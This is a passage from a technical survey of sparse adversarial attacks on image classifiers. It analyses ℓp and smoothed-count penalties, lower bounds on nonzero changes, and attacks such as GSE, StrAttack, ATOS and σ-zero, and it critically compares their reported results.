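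The penalty can favour the sparser of two perturbations where the ℓ1 norm does not. In the earlier linear example with three features, the ℓ1 norm is smaller for (0.125, 1, 0.5) than for (0, 1, 0.83), although the second perturbation changes only two features. The half-power penalty reverses the order, with 2.06 for the first and 1.91 for the second. But a value of p below 1 does not guarantee this. With p = 0.7, the values are 1.85 and 1.88, so the penalty still favours the perturbation that changes all three features.

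### A lower bound on every nonzero change

Suppose that changing one entry never alters the loss by more than G per unit of change. If the loss is differentiable, G is the largest size that any of its partial derivatives can reach. Now take a local minimum in which some entry has a nonzero value t, and move that entry towards zero by a tiny amount h. The penalty falls by about λp|t|^(p − 1)·h, and the loss rises by at most G·h. At a local minimum this move cannot be an improvement, so

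λp|t|^(p − 1) ≤ G

Since p − 1 is negative, rearranging gives a lower limit on the size of the change:

|t| ≥ (λp/G)^(1/(1 − p))

With p = 1/2 and λ = G = 0.1, the lower bound is (0.05/0.1)² = 0.25, so every changed entry must move by at least 0.25, or about 64 of 255 grey levels. The ℓ1 norm gives no such bound, because its slope is the same at a change of 0.001 as at 0.5.

The limits on pixel values do not weaken this argument, because an entry can always move back towards its original value. However, the limits rule out some changes. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so in this example no local minimum raises it. A magnitude cap has a similar effect. With a cap of 0.05, as in the homotopy attack's experiments, the unaltered image would be the only local minimum unless λ were below about 0.045.

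Chen, Xu and Ye (2010) proved the bound for squared-error losses in *Lower Bound Theory of Nonzero Entries in Solutions of ℓ2-ℓp Minimization*. Lu (2012), in *Iterative Reweighted Minimization Methods for lp Regularized Unconstrained Nonlinear Programming*, extended it to any loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Both proofs calculate G, the limit on the gradient, from the starting point, assuming that the algorithm never ends with a higher objective than it started with. In Lu's version, G = √(2LΔ), where Δ is the starting objective minus the lowest possible loss. A starting point with a lower objective reduces Δ and so raises the bound.

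A second bound uses curvature. At a local minimum, the objective cannot curve downwards along any nonzero entry. The penalty curves downwards by λp(1 − p)|t|^(p − 2), and the loss can compensate with an upward curvature of at most L, which gives

|t| ≥ (λp(1 − p)/L)^(1/(2 − p))

The two bounds can differ greatly. If p = 1/2, λ = 0.1, L = 1 and the starting objective is 0.5 above the lowest possible loss, then G is 1. The first bound is then 0.0025, less than one grey level, while the curvature bound is 0.086. Chen and colleagues found the first bound more effective in their least-squares tests, especially with a good starting point. Both bounds hold, so one can use the larger.

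A minimum size for each change also limits the number of changes. In this example, each changed entry adds at least 0.1 × √0.086, or about 0.029, to the penalty. The total penalty cannot exceed the gap of 0.5, so a local minimum that is no worse than the starting point changes at most 17 entries. Chen and colleagues derive a limit of this kind from the first bound.

### Which bounds hold for ReLU networks

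A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. The simple argument for the first bound still works, because it needs only a limit on how fast the loss can change, and ReLU networks with the usual losses have one. Lu's formula for G does not apply, because the jumps in the gradient rule out a finite L. G would have to be calculated another way, for example from the network's weights, and limits calculated this way are often far above the slopes that occur in practice. With p = 1/2, overestimating G by a factor of 10 lowers the bound by a factor of 100, from 0.25 to 0.0025.

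The curvature bound fails for the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which falls to zero once the target's logit reaches the highest of the others. This loss has no curvature within each linear piece, so the objective curves downwards along every nonzero entry and cannot have a local minimum there. Nonzero entries can still occur at the limits of the pixel range or at kinks where two pieces meet, although the formula with L = 0 would rule them out.

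The most useful kink in the loss is at the point where the attack succeeds. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 per unit until an entry reaches 0.5, and is flat beyond that. With λ = 0.05 and p = 1/2, the penalty's slope at 0.5 is about 0.035. Just below 0.5 the loss falls faster than the penalty rises, and above 0.5 only the penalty changes, so the entry settles at exactly 0.5.

### The unaltered image is also a local minimum

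The steep slope that removes small changes also prevents new ones from appearing. Changing an entry from zero to t costs λ|t|ᵖ and reduces the loss by at most G|t|, so it can only pay if

|t| > (λ/G)^(1/(1 − p))

If every change is smaller than this, the total penalty exceeds any possible reduction in the loss. The zero vector, which leaves the image unaltered, is therefore a local minimum for every positive λ. Chen and colleagues call it the "trivial local minimizer" of their problem.

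Setting p = 1/2 and λ = G = 0.1 guarantees that any change to a pixel value is at least 0.25, but it also puts the threshold at 1, the largest change possible. No valid perturbation then has a lower objective than the unaltered image. Halving λ to 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.25 and the guaranteed minimum size to 0.0625.

The same comparison gives a stronger condition for the global minimum. Any single entry can always be reset to zero, so every nonzero entry at the global minimum must reach the threshold. This argument does not require a smooth loss either. The table gives both lower limits for λ = G/2.

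| p | Lower limit at a local minimum | Lower limit at the global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

When p is close to 1, the penalty behaves almost like the ℓ1 norm and both limits fall below a grey level. When p is close to 0, the penalty is nearly flat away from zero, so a descent method can stop with many small changes that would be better removed. Intermediate values of p give more useful guarantees for local minima, which algorithms usually find.

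### How three penalties treat the same gradient step

The proximal step that Zhu and colleagues used for the exact count also works with other penalties. Let s be an entry's value after the gradient step. With a step size of 1, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the rest of the proximal step is:

minimise ½(t − s)² + λ · penalty(t)

The ℓ1 solution shrinks s by λ, as in EAD, and the ℓ0 solution keeps s only if |s| is above √(2λ). For p = 1/2, the solution is zero if |s| is at most (3/2)·λ^(2/3). Above that threshold, the solution is

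t = (2/3)·s·(1 + cos(2π/3 − (2/3)·arccos((λ/4)·(|s|/3)^(−3/2))))

The cosines appear because setting the slope to zero gives a cubic equation in the square root of t. The table shows the results of applying all three rules to the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.15) with λ = 0.1.

| Penalty | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 0.10 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.05) |
| ℓp with p = 1/2 | 0.32 | (0.42, 0.31, 0) |
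| ℓ0 count | 0.45 | (0.50, 0, 0) |

The half-power rule removes the smallest entry and reduces the larger of the other two by 0.08 and the smaller by 0.09. An entry just above the threshold of 0.32 becomes about 0.22, so the rule never returns a nonzero value smaller than that.

The same λ does not have the same strength under each penalty, so the table shows the shape of the rules, not which is best. Lowering λ to 0.05 for the count reduces its threshold to 0.32. The result becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0), which has the same support as under the half-power rule, but the two remaining entries keep their full size. Raising λ to 0.2 for the ℓ1 norm also removes the third entry, but shrinks the other two to 0.3 and 0.2.

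The step size determines whether the attack can leave the unaltered image. With a step size η, the gradient step moves a zero entry by η|g|, where g is its gradient, and ηλ replaces λ in the rules. Under the ℓ1 norm, the entry becomes nonzero if |g| exceeds λ, whatever the step size. Under the half-power penalty, it becomes nonzero only if η exceeds 27λ²/(8|g|³), which is about 0.34 when λ = 0.01 and |g| = 0.1. If the steps are too small to move any entry, the attack returns the original image every time, even though smaller steps are usually safer in optimisation. An attack with this penalty therefore needs either a large first step or a starting perturbation that is already nonzero.

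### Support shrinking

A method that shrinks the support needs a starting perturbation with many nonzero entries, because once an entry reaches zero, the method fixes it there and optimises only the others. Lin and colleagues base their version on a support inclusion analysis, which they connect to the lower bound. The general idea works because the penalty is so steep at zero that small moves would not take an entry away from it anyway. Fixing these entries makes the problem smaller in each round and avoids the infinite slope, since the penalty is smooth wherever the remaining entries are nonzero.

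Unlike the homotopy attack, which grows the support, this attack shrinks it, as the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack does. The Carlini–Wagner attack removes one pixel at a time, but the penalty here can set many entries to zero in a single round. Neither attack can restore an entry that an earlier round removed by mistake.

Numerical solvers often stop at small nonzero values such as 0.003, which contribute almost nothing but would count as changes. If the lower bound is 0.0625, no local minimum contains such an entry, so thresholding can set it to zero. For the least-squares problem, Chen and colleagues show that thresholding recovers exactly the support of a true solution if the smooth approximation is accurate enough. They apply their bounds before and after the main gradient method.

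The bound describes local minima, so making this cut early in an attack may remove an entry that is still growing. Removing several small changes together can also return the image to its original class, so the attack has to recheck the prediction afterwards.

### Reweighting the remaining entries

On the remaining support, a common approach is to replace the ℓp penalty by a weighted ℓ1 norm. The curve |t|ᵖ bends downwards on each side of zero, so its tangent at the current value tₖ lies above it:

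|t|ᵖ ≤ |tₖ|ᵖ + p|tₖ|^(p − 1)·(|t| − |tₖ|)

The slope of the tangent, p|tₖ|^(p − 1), becomes that entry's weight in the next round. For p = 1/2, an entry of 0.25 gets weight 1 and an entry of 0.01 gets weight 5. The tangent touches the curve at tₖ and lies above it elsewhere, so any step that reduces the weighted objective reduces the original one by at least as much.

The weights make the result depend on earlier rounds. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a gradient step moves these two entries to 0.30 and 0.40. The weighted rule subtracts 0.1 from the first and 0.5 from the second, which gives 0.20 and 0. The exact half-power rule, which does not use the previous values, would remove the first entry and keep the second at 0.31. Reweighting therefore tends to keep entries that were already large, even when the latest gradient step makes others larger.

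An entry at zero has an infinite weight, so it stays at zero, just as it does under support shrinking. Many methods avoid this by adding a small constant to |tₖ| when calculating the weight. With a constant of 0.01, an entry at zero gets a weight of 5 and could become nonzero again. The earlier methods had to reduce this constant towards zero during the run to reach a solution of the original problem.

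Lu's method keeps the approximation fixed. It replaces the steepest part of the curve with a straight tangent line, which limits the slope. If the limit is above G/λ, the loss cannot balance the penalty on the straight part, so no local minimum can have a nonzero entry there. For p = 1/2, λ = 0.05 and G = 0.1, a slope limit of 4 is enough. This limit changes the penalty only for magnitudes below 0.016, and every nonzero entry at a local minimum has magnitude at least 0.0625.

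An infinite slope is therefore sufficient for these results but not necessary. In *Lower Bounds of Nonzero Entries in Solutions*, Chen, Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for a twice-differentiable loss with limits on each variable. Their theorem also covers penalties with a finite slope, such as log(1 + a|t|), if they curve downwards strongly enough near zero. With a = 2 and L = 1, for example, a nonzero entry between its limits must be at least 0.5. An entry at its limit may be smaller, so their general bound cannot exceed the smallest nonzero distance from a pixel value to black or white, which may be a single grey level in an 8-bit photograph.

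### ADMM: two copies of the perturbation

Each round still has to minimise the network's loss together with the penalty. ADMM separates the two by giving each its own copy of the perturbation. With δ as the copy for the penalty, z as the copy for the loss and u as a running correction, ADMM repeats three steps:

1. Choose δ to minimise the penalty of δ plus (ρ/2)‖δ − z + u‖².
2. Choose z to minimise J(x + z) plus (ρ/2)‖δ − z + u‖².
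3. Add δ − z to u.

The first step uses no network gradients and often has an exact thresholding formula, while the second uses those gradients but not the penalty. The constant ρ sets how strongly the steps pull the copies together, and u accumulates their remaining difference.

As an example with one entry, suppose the penalty is 0.1·|δ|, ½(z − 0.5)² stands in for the network's loss, and ρ = 1. With δ = z, the minimum is at 0.4. Starting from z = 0.5 and u = 0, the three steps give δ = 0.4, z = 0.45 and u = −0.05, in that order. In the next two rounds δ stays at 0.4 while z moves to 0.425 and then 0.4125. The gap between z and δ halves each round, and u approaches −0.1, which offsets the penalty's slope of 0.1.

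Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, had already used this method for white-box, targeted attacks. They apply the distortion measure to one copy of the image and the Carlini–Wagner margin loss to the other. They keep the second copy valid with the same tanh substitution as Carlini and Wagner, and optimise it with Adam, a standard gradient method. Switching between the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures mainly means changing the step that updates the first copy.

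For the ℓ0 count, solving that step exactly keeps an entry only if its proposed change exceeds √(2/ρ). With ρ = 20 the threshold is 0.32, but with ρ = 2 it is 1, which would set every ordinary pixel change to zero. So ρ controls how sparse the perturbation is, as well as holding the copies together.

Zhao and colleagues report a 100% success rate and less distortion than the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks by each measure. They also claim that ADMM adds no error beyond that of the gradient method and converges faster than earlier iterative attacks. But the standard convergence theory assumes convex functions, and neither the ℓ0 count nor a network's loss is convex. The two copies may also differ when the algorithm stops, so the dense copy could fool the network while the sparse copy does not. An attack therefore has to test the sparse copy before reporting its count.

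### Using the ℓp penalty as a budget

One can also cap the ℓp penalty at γ and minimise the loss under that limit. For p = 1/2 and γ = 1, the limit allows one change of 1, two changes of 0.25 or four changes of 0.0625, so spreading the perturbation over more entries allows much less total change. The set of allowed perturbations, called an ℓp ball, is not convex, and finding the point in it nearest to a given point is NP-hard.

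Wang, Yang and Deng (2021), in *A Hybrid First-Order Method for Nonconvex ℓp-Ball Constrained Optimization*, avoid that projection by combining two kinds of step. If the current point is strictly inside the ℓp ball, their method finds the entry with the largest gradient and moves towards a boundary point where only that entry is nonzero. If the current point is on the boundary, the method keeps every zero entry at zero and replaces the ℓp limit with a weighted ℓ1 limit, using the same weights as before.

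For example, when p = 1/2, entries of 0.25 and 0.01 use up a budget of 0.6 exactly, since their square roots are 0.5 and 0.1. Their weights are 1 and 5, so the new values a and b must satisfy a + 5b ≤ 0.30. If a gradient step gives (0.35, 0.02), the nearest allowed point is (0.30, 0), which removes the smaller entry and increases the larger one. This point uses only about 0.55 of the 0.6 budget, so the next step is of the first kind and can add a new entry. The support therefore shrinks only while the method is on the edge of the budget, and an entry removed by mistake can return.

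Wang and colleagues prove that every accumulation point of the sequence satisfies the first-order conditions, and that the method reaches an error of e within O(1/e²) iterations. As with the homotopy attack, these conditions are weak because entries at zero satisfy them automatically.

Wang and colleagues mention adversarial examples as an application, but their experiments cover projection onto the ℓp ball and the recovery of sparse signals. Their problem has no limits on individual entries. With p = 1/2 and γ = 4, the target of the first kind of step is a single change of 16, although a pixel value in an image can change by at most 1. An attack would need to add the pixel limits to both steps.

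### The comparison with FMN-ℓ0

The main baseline Lin and colleagues name is FMN-ℓ0, the ℓ0 version of the attack from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes, it starts with a zero perturbation and an infinite budget for the perturbation's size, so the budget doesn't limit the first steps. It then alternates between lowering the budget while the image remains misclassified and moving the perturbation towards misclassification within that budget.

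The ℓ0 version of FMN stays within its budget by keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. If a gradient step gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.15), a budget of two leaves (0.5, 0.4, 0) and a budget of one leaves (0.5, 0, 0). A penalty instead determines how large an entry must be to be kept. FMN does not need a λ, but it can zero a useful entry that starts small before that entry has grown enough to rank among the largest.

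FMN was a reasonable baseline for its time. In its original experiments, it consistently found smaller perturbations than the competing ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks and was up to three times as fast per query. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, it only matched other attacks.

Lin and colleagues tested NLA in targeted and untargeted attacks on several datasets and networks. They report a 100% success rate in almost all cases and, on average, roughly 14% fewer changed pixels than FMN-ℓ0. The pixel count is more informative than the success rate, because an attack with no limit on the number of pixels it changes can usually succeed.

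A 14% gain is small compared with some differences caused by an attack's settings, such as the choice between logits and probabilities in JSMA. *HO-FMN* was developed because FMN's performance depends on its configuration, although *HO-FMN* considers only the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions. An average over several datasets and networks can also hide large gains on some and none on others.

NLA and FMN-ℓ0 also differ in their algorithms, so the result does not show that the ℓp penalty is better than the ℓ0 count in general. NLA penalises changes and shrinks the support, while FMN-ℓ0 projects onto a varying budget. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* compared ℓ1-APGD with a Frank–Wolfe attack and showed that sparsity can depend on the algorithm as well as on p. In that comparison, adversarial training generally made both attacks less sparse and largely removed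 a visible difference in where they placed their changes. A test of the penalty alone would use the same algorithm and the same number of gradient computations for several values of p, and would include adversarially trained networks.

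## GSE: a half-power penalty for groups of pixels

The non-Lipschitz attack penalises each position separately, so its penalty is the same whether the changed pixels are adjacent or scattered across the image. GSE (group-wise sparse and explainable) uses the half-power penalty to choose pixels that are close together. It is a white-box attack with targeted and untargeted versions.

### Why an attack might change pixels in clusters

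Sadiku and colleagues want clusters for two reasons. Scattered changes look like noise, so a person can't easily tell which part of an object they affect. Strong isolated changes also stand out from their surroundings, and the half-power penalty tends to produce them when used alone.

Attacks that cluster their changes usually have to change more pixels. Heshmati and colleagues measured this with ATOS, a 2025 attack that can penalise either single pixels or groups. In untargeted attacks, penalising groups instead of single pixels raised the average number of changed pixels from 6 to 15 on a CIFAR-10 network, and from 98 to 666 on ResNet152, an ImageNet network. A cluster attack can therefore be good at finding clustered changes and still change many more pixels than the minimum.

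### Penalties on groups

*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StrAttack, which divides the image into square groups of pixels and penalises the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms. This works like an ℓ1 norm applied to whole groups. Each proximal step sets a group to zero if its norm is below a threshold, and otherwise shrinks all its entries by the same factor.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and two groups have proposed changes of (0.4, 0.03) and (0.05, 0.05). The first group has a norm of 0.40 and becomes (0.30, 0.02), while the second has a norm of 0.07 and becomes (0, 0). The 0.03 change is kept, though reduced, because the other change in its group is large, while both 0.05 changes are removed.

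StrAttack combines this penalty with the Carlini–Wagner loss and a squared ℓ2 term. It solves the problem with ADMM, using separate copies of the perturbation for the loss, the ℓ2 term, the groups and the limits on pixel values. A refinement step then fixes the small entries at zero and optimises the rest without the group penalty.

On CIFAR-10 with random target classes, StrAttack changed 487 entries on average and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack changed 2,956, though their perturbations had almost the same ℓ2 norm (0.353 and 0.347). When Xu and colleagues removed the smallest changes from the Carlini–Wagner perturbations to match StrAttack's count, only 6.7% of them still worked.

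FWnucl, a later attack by Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, limits the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each group's matrix of changes. It uses a Frank–Wolfe method to stay within this limit. The group version of the homotopy attack counts the groups that contain any change. All these attacks need the groups to be defined in advance, whereas GSE forms them during the attack.

### Phase one: growing a region

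GSE gives each pixel its own penalty weight λ. In each round of phase one, it does the following:

1. It takes a gradient step, applies the half-power thresholding formula and extrapolates from the last two results to speed up progress.
2. It makes a map with 1 at every changed pixel and 0 elsewhere, and blurs it so that nearby pixels also get positive values.
3. Where the blurred map is positive, it divides λ by 1 plus the map's value. Elsewhere it divides λ by a constant q, which is less than 1 in the experiments and so raises the penalty.

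Suppose a row of five pixels starts with λ = 1 and only the middle one changes. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the blurred map is (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). With q = 0.25, the value used on CIFAR-10, the new values of λ are (4, 0.8, 0.67, 0.8, 4). The threshold for changing a pixel is proportional to λ^(2/3), so it falls by 14% for the middle pixel's two neighbours and rises by a factor of 2.5 for the outer pixels.

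The first few pixels therefore largely determine where the region grows. A pixel that stays outside the blurred area for three rounds has its λ multiplied by 64. Since one round can at most halve λ, the pixel must then spend more than six rounds near the region before its λ falls below the starting value. On ImageNet, q is 0.9, so λ rises by only 11% per round and separate clusters can form more easily.

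GSE sets the starting λ by searching first for the largest value at which one step changes anything, then for a value at which the whole attack succeeds.

After 30 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet, GSE selects every pixel whose λ is below its starting value. The selection can include neighbours that phase one never changed. Sadiku and colleagues present this phase "only as a heuristic", and no theorem shows that it finds the smallest region or the most effective one.

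### Phase two: optimising inside the region

Phase two drops the half-power penalty and solves a simpler problem:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + μ‖δ‖₂ subject to δ = 0 outside the region

The loss L falls as the model's prediction moves towards the target class t, and μ controls the size of the perturbation. GSE uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and sets all changes outside the region to zero after each step.

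Sadiku and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to running the unconstrained method on the region alone. For a region of 40 colour pixels, for example, the steps are the same as for a problem with 120 variables. They conclude that the method converges, but the standard guarantee for Nesterov's method again requires a convex loss. The proof therefore shows that fixing the region does not harm the optimiser, but it does not establish that the optimiser finds the best perturbation.

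Nothing in phase two pushes individual pixels back to zero, so the size of the region largely determines the pixel count. A longer phase one makes the region more compact but not smaller. On 1,000 ImageNet images, extending phase one from 10 to 100 rounds reduced the average number of connected clusters from 16.3 to 4.4 but increased the number of changed pixels from 1,260 to 1,433.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

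The table compares GSE with the group version of the homotopy attack and with SAPF on a ResNet20. All three attacks always succeeded. The test used only 100 images because the homotopy attack was so slow.

| Attack | Pixels, untargeted | Clusters, untargeted | ℓ2 norm, untargeted | Seconds per image, untargeted | Pixels, targeted | ℓ2 norm, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 42.5 | 1.88 | 0.76 | 2.93 | 107 | 1.13 |
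| Homotopy, group version | 55.3 | 2.78 | 0.64 | 499 | 113 | 1.05 |
| SAPF | 87.3 | 4.59 | 0.41 | 250 | 109 | 0.78 |

GSE has a large speed advantage, but its pixel counts are harder to interpret. In untargeted attacks it changed 23% fewer pixels than the homotopy attack and 51% fewer than SAPF, but it changed each pixel more. If every changed pixel changes in all three channels, the typical change per entry is about 0.067 for GSE, 0.050 for the homotopy attack and 0.025 for SAPF. Part of the lower count may come from these larger changes, as in the GreedyFool tests with different caps.

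In targeted attacks, GSE's lead shrinks to 2% over SAPF and 5% over the homotopy attack, which is too small to rely on much with 100 images. The tuning also favoured GSE, because Sadiku and colleagues chose its settings by a grid search that minimised the number of pixels plus the number of clusters, but used the recommended settings for the homotopy attack.

In targeted attacks on another CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet, SAPF changed fewer pixels than GSE (91.9 on average, compared with 112). Both succeeded in 94.8% of attempts, so the 100% success rate in the GSE abstract does not hold for every network tested.

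### ImageNet and an adversarially trained network

Sadiku and colleagues compared GSE with StrAttack and FWnucl on 10,000 images per dataset. The table gives the average number of pixels changed by successful untargeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Network | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 41.7 | 118 | 460 (94.6%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1,629 | 7,265 | 13,760 (47.4%) |
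| ImageNet, vision transformer | 941 | 3,589 | 7,515 (57.9%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, adversarially trained | 14,246 (98.5%) | 16,163 | 26,542 (35.1%) |

On the ordinary ResNet50, GSE changed 1,629 pixels, 78% fewer than StrAttack. This is about 1.8% of a 299 × 299 image, although the paper's text gives 0.5%. GSE took 3.2 seconds per image, and StrAttack took 15.2. In targeted attacks on the same network, the gap in pixels was smaller, as GSE changed 12,014 and StrAttack changed 15,071.

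FWnucl's low success rate partly reflects its fixed budget, which may be too small for many images. The low rate also complicates one of GSE's headline results, a 38.4% improvement in group sparsity on ImageNet. This figure matches a comparison with FWnucl in targeted attacks on the vision transformer, where FWnucl's average covers only the 11.2% of attempts that succeeded.

The adversarially trained ResNet50 had been trained to withstand dense perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3. To fool it, GSE had to change about 16% of the image's pixels, almost nine times as many as for the ordinary ResNet50, and the average ℓ2 norm rose from 1.50 to 13.9. GSE's lead over StrAttack shrank to 12%. The larger perturbations show that the training made the attack much harder, although Sadiku and colleagues suggest that robust models struggle to defend against GSE.

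### ATOS: a smoothed count over overlapping groups

ATOS avoids a separate selection phase by building the preference for clusters into its penalty:

sum over groups of 1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂²/(2σ²))

where δ_G is the part of the perturbation in group G. Each term is 0 for an unchanged group and approaches 1 as the changes grow. With σ = 0.1, a group with norm 0.05 adds 0.12 and one with norm 0.3 adds 0.99. As σ shrinks, the sum approaches the number of changed groups.

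On CIFAR-10 the groups are all the 4 × 4 windows in the image. A pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows, so changing it alone adds at most 16 to the penalty. Changing the pixel beside it as well adds only 4 more, while changing a distant pixel adds another 16. In StrAttack, by contrast, overlapping groups raised the average number of changed entries on CIFAR-10 from 487 to 562. Xu and colleagues say this is because at least two groups control each overlapping area.

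ATOS starts with σ large enough to make the penalty convex, then lowers σ in stages, usually by half each time. Heshmati and colleagues derive a safe step size for the penalty and prove convergence to a critical point under certain conditions. As with the homotopy attack, this convergence does not guarantee the fewest possible changes.

Unlike the half-power penalty, the smoothed count has zero slope at zero. The gradient can therefore move entries away from zero at the start, but the penalty does not push small changes all the way back to zero. ATOS gets exact zeros by rounding the final changes to whole grey levels. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack increases the weight on the loss and starts again.

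Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE on three networks, counting changed pixels and the 8 × 8 windows that contain at least one. The targeted attacks aimed for the class with the lowest predicted probability. ATOS always succeeded, and GSE succeeded in 98.4% to 100% of attempts.

| Network and attack | GSE pixels | ATOS pixels | GSE windows | ATOS windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN, untargeted | 29 | 15 | 150 | 146 |
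| CIFAR-10 CNN, targeted | 75 | 52 | 267 | 259 |
| ImageNet ResNet152, untargeted | 558 | 666 | 1,392 | 998 |
| ImageNet ResNet152, targeted | 2,953 | 1,957 | 5,830 | 2,261 |
| ImageNet ViT, untargeted | 374 | 860 | 1,107 | 860 |
| ImageNet ViT, targeted | 2,325 | 2,644 | 5,113 | 2,644 |

ATOS touched fewer windows in all six tests but changed fewer pixels in only three. Its pixel and window counts on the vision transformer are identical, which is probably an error, because a square of about 860 pixels that doesn't reach the border would touch roughly 1,300 windows. On CIFAR-10 the window counts are nearly equal, so the clearest evidence that ATOS makes more compact changes comes from ResNet152.

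The group homotopy attack, used as a baseline, gave very different results in two studies. In the tests by Sadiku and colleagues, it always succeeded and changed 55.3 pixels on average. In the tests by Heshmati and colleagues, which used a different CIFAR-10 network and required the changes to be less visible, its untargeted version succeeded on 63% of images and changed 309 pixels.

### Does overlap with a saliency map explain the model?

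The interpretability score, which Xu and colleagues introduced, measures how much of a perturbation falls on entries with high saliency. It uses a simpler version of JSMA's saliency map that considers only the original and target classes. The score marks the entries above a chosen percentile and computes

‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where B is 1 at marked entries and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If δ = (0.3, 0.4) and only the second entry is marked, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A perturbation that changes every entry equally, ignoring the map, still scores 0.32 when 10% of entries are marked, because the score is then the square root of 0.1.

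GSE scored higher than StrAttack and FWnucl in tests by Sadiku and colleagues, and all three scored higher than Sparse-RS and an ℓ0 projected-gradient attack. However, the map comes from the same kind of gradients that white-box attacks follow, so some overlap is expected. An attack restricted to marked entries would score 1 on any model, even if those entries didn't explain the model's decisions. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, so its lower score doesn't mean that the pixels it changes matter less to the model.

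The score also does not depend on the direction of the changes. Lowering an entry counts toward the score even if the map marks that entry as useful to raise, while an effective change at an unmarked entry does not count. Like JSMA, the score misses pixels that matter only in combination.

Class activation maps give a less circular test because they use the activations in a network's last convolutional layer instead of input gradients. Using these maps on 500 ImageNet examples, Xu and colleagues obtained average scores of 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, so StrAttack's changes are more focused on the regions that the network associates with the original class. But the Carlini–Wagner attack scores fairly well while changing nearly every pixel, so an attack can score high even if a person couldn't read its perturbation as an explanation.

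Heshmati and colleagues found that even group perturbations on ordinary networks were not meaningful to the human eye. They report that on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ATOS added recognisable features of the new class. They call these images counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to decide differently. This is a more direct explanation than overlap with a map, but the evidence is a few example images, with no test of whether they help people predict what the model will do.

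## σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

ATOS smooths the count of changed groups so that gradient descent can lower it. σ-zero applies the same idea to the count of changed entries. Cinà and colleagues designed σ-zero as a white-box, untargeted attack for the minimum-count problem.

### The smooth count

The number of changed entries equals the sum of sign(δᵢ)², because the sign is −1 or 1 for a changed entry and 0 for an unchanged one. σ-zero replaces sign(δᵢ) with δᵢ/√(δᵢ² + σ), which turns the count into

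sum over i of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

A small σ makes each term close to 0 or 1. A term equals one half when the change has size √σ. At the default σ of 0.001, that is 0.032, or about 8 grey levels. The table uses this default and also lists the slope of the half-power penalty for comparison.

| Size of change | Smooth count | Slope of smooth count | Slope of half-power penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 | 0.71 |
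| 0.15 | 0.957 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 50 |

The slope of the smooth count is 2σδ/(δ² + σ)². It peaks at a change of 0.018 and, unlike the half-power penalty's slope, falls back toward zero as the change shrinks. Like ATOS's penalty, the smooth count therefore lets new changes appear but does not push tiny ones to exactly zero. Tiny changes also add very little to it. Changing all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 gives a smooth count of 3.07, about the same as three large changes. σ-zero therefore needs a separate threshold to get a sparse result.

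### A loss that switches off

With d as the number of entries, the attack solves

minimise L(x + δ) + (smooth count of δ)/d subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

While the model predicts the correct class, the loss L is that class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus 1. Once the model errs, L is zero. The objective's second term is always below 1, so every successful perturbation has a lower objective than every unsuccessful one. σ-zero therefore needs neither the weight λ that the homotopy attack has to lower in stages nor Carlini and Wagner's search over c.

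The extra 1 affects only this ranking, because the attack treats its gradient as zero. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the difference between the logits has a gradient, which drives the attack mostly towards an error. Once the model misclassifies the input, only the smooth count has a gradient, so the attack tries to remove changes. If removing a change restores the correct prediction, the logit difference has a gradient again.

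### One round of the attack

The attack starts from a zero perturbation, with a step size of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3. Each round does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the objective and divides it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest step equals the step size.
2. It takes the step and clips the image to the valid range.
3. It sets every change smaller than τ to zero.
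4. It lowers the step size along a cosine curve.
5. It raises τ by 0.01 times the step size if the model now errs, and lowers it by the same amount if not.
6. It saves the perturbation if the model errs and the perturbation has fewer changes than the best so far.

Suppose three entries start at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first normalised gradient is (−1, −0.5, 0.125). The gradient step gives changes of (1, 0.5, −0.125), clipping reduces them to (0.8, 0.4, −0.125), and the threshold sets the third to zero, leaving (0.8, 0.4, 0). If the model misclassifies the result, the attack saves these two changes and raises τ to about 0.31.

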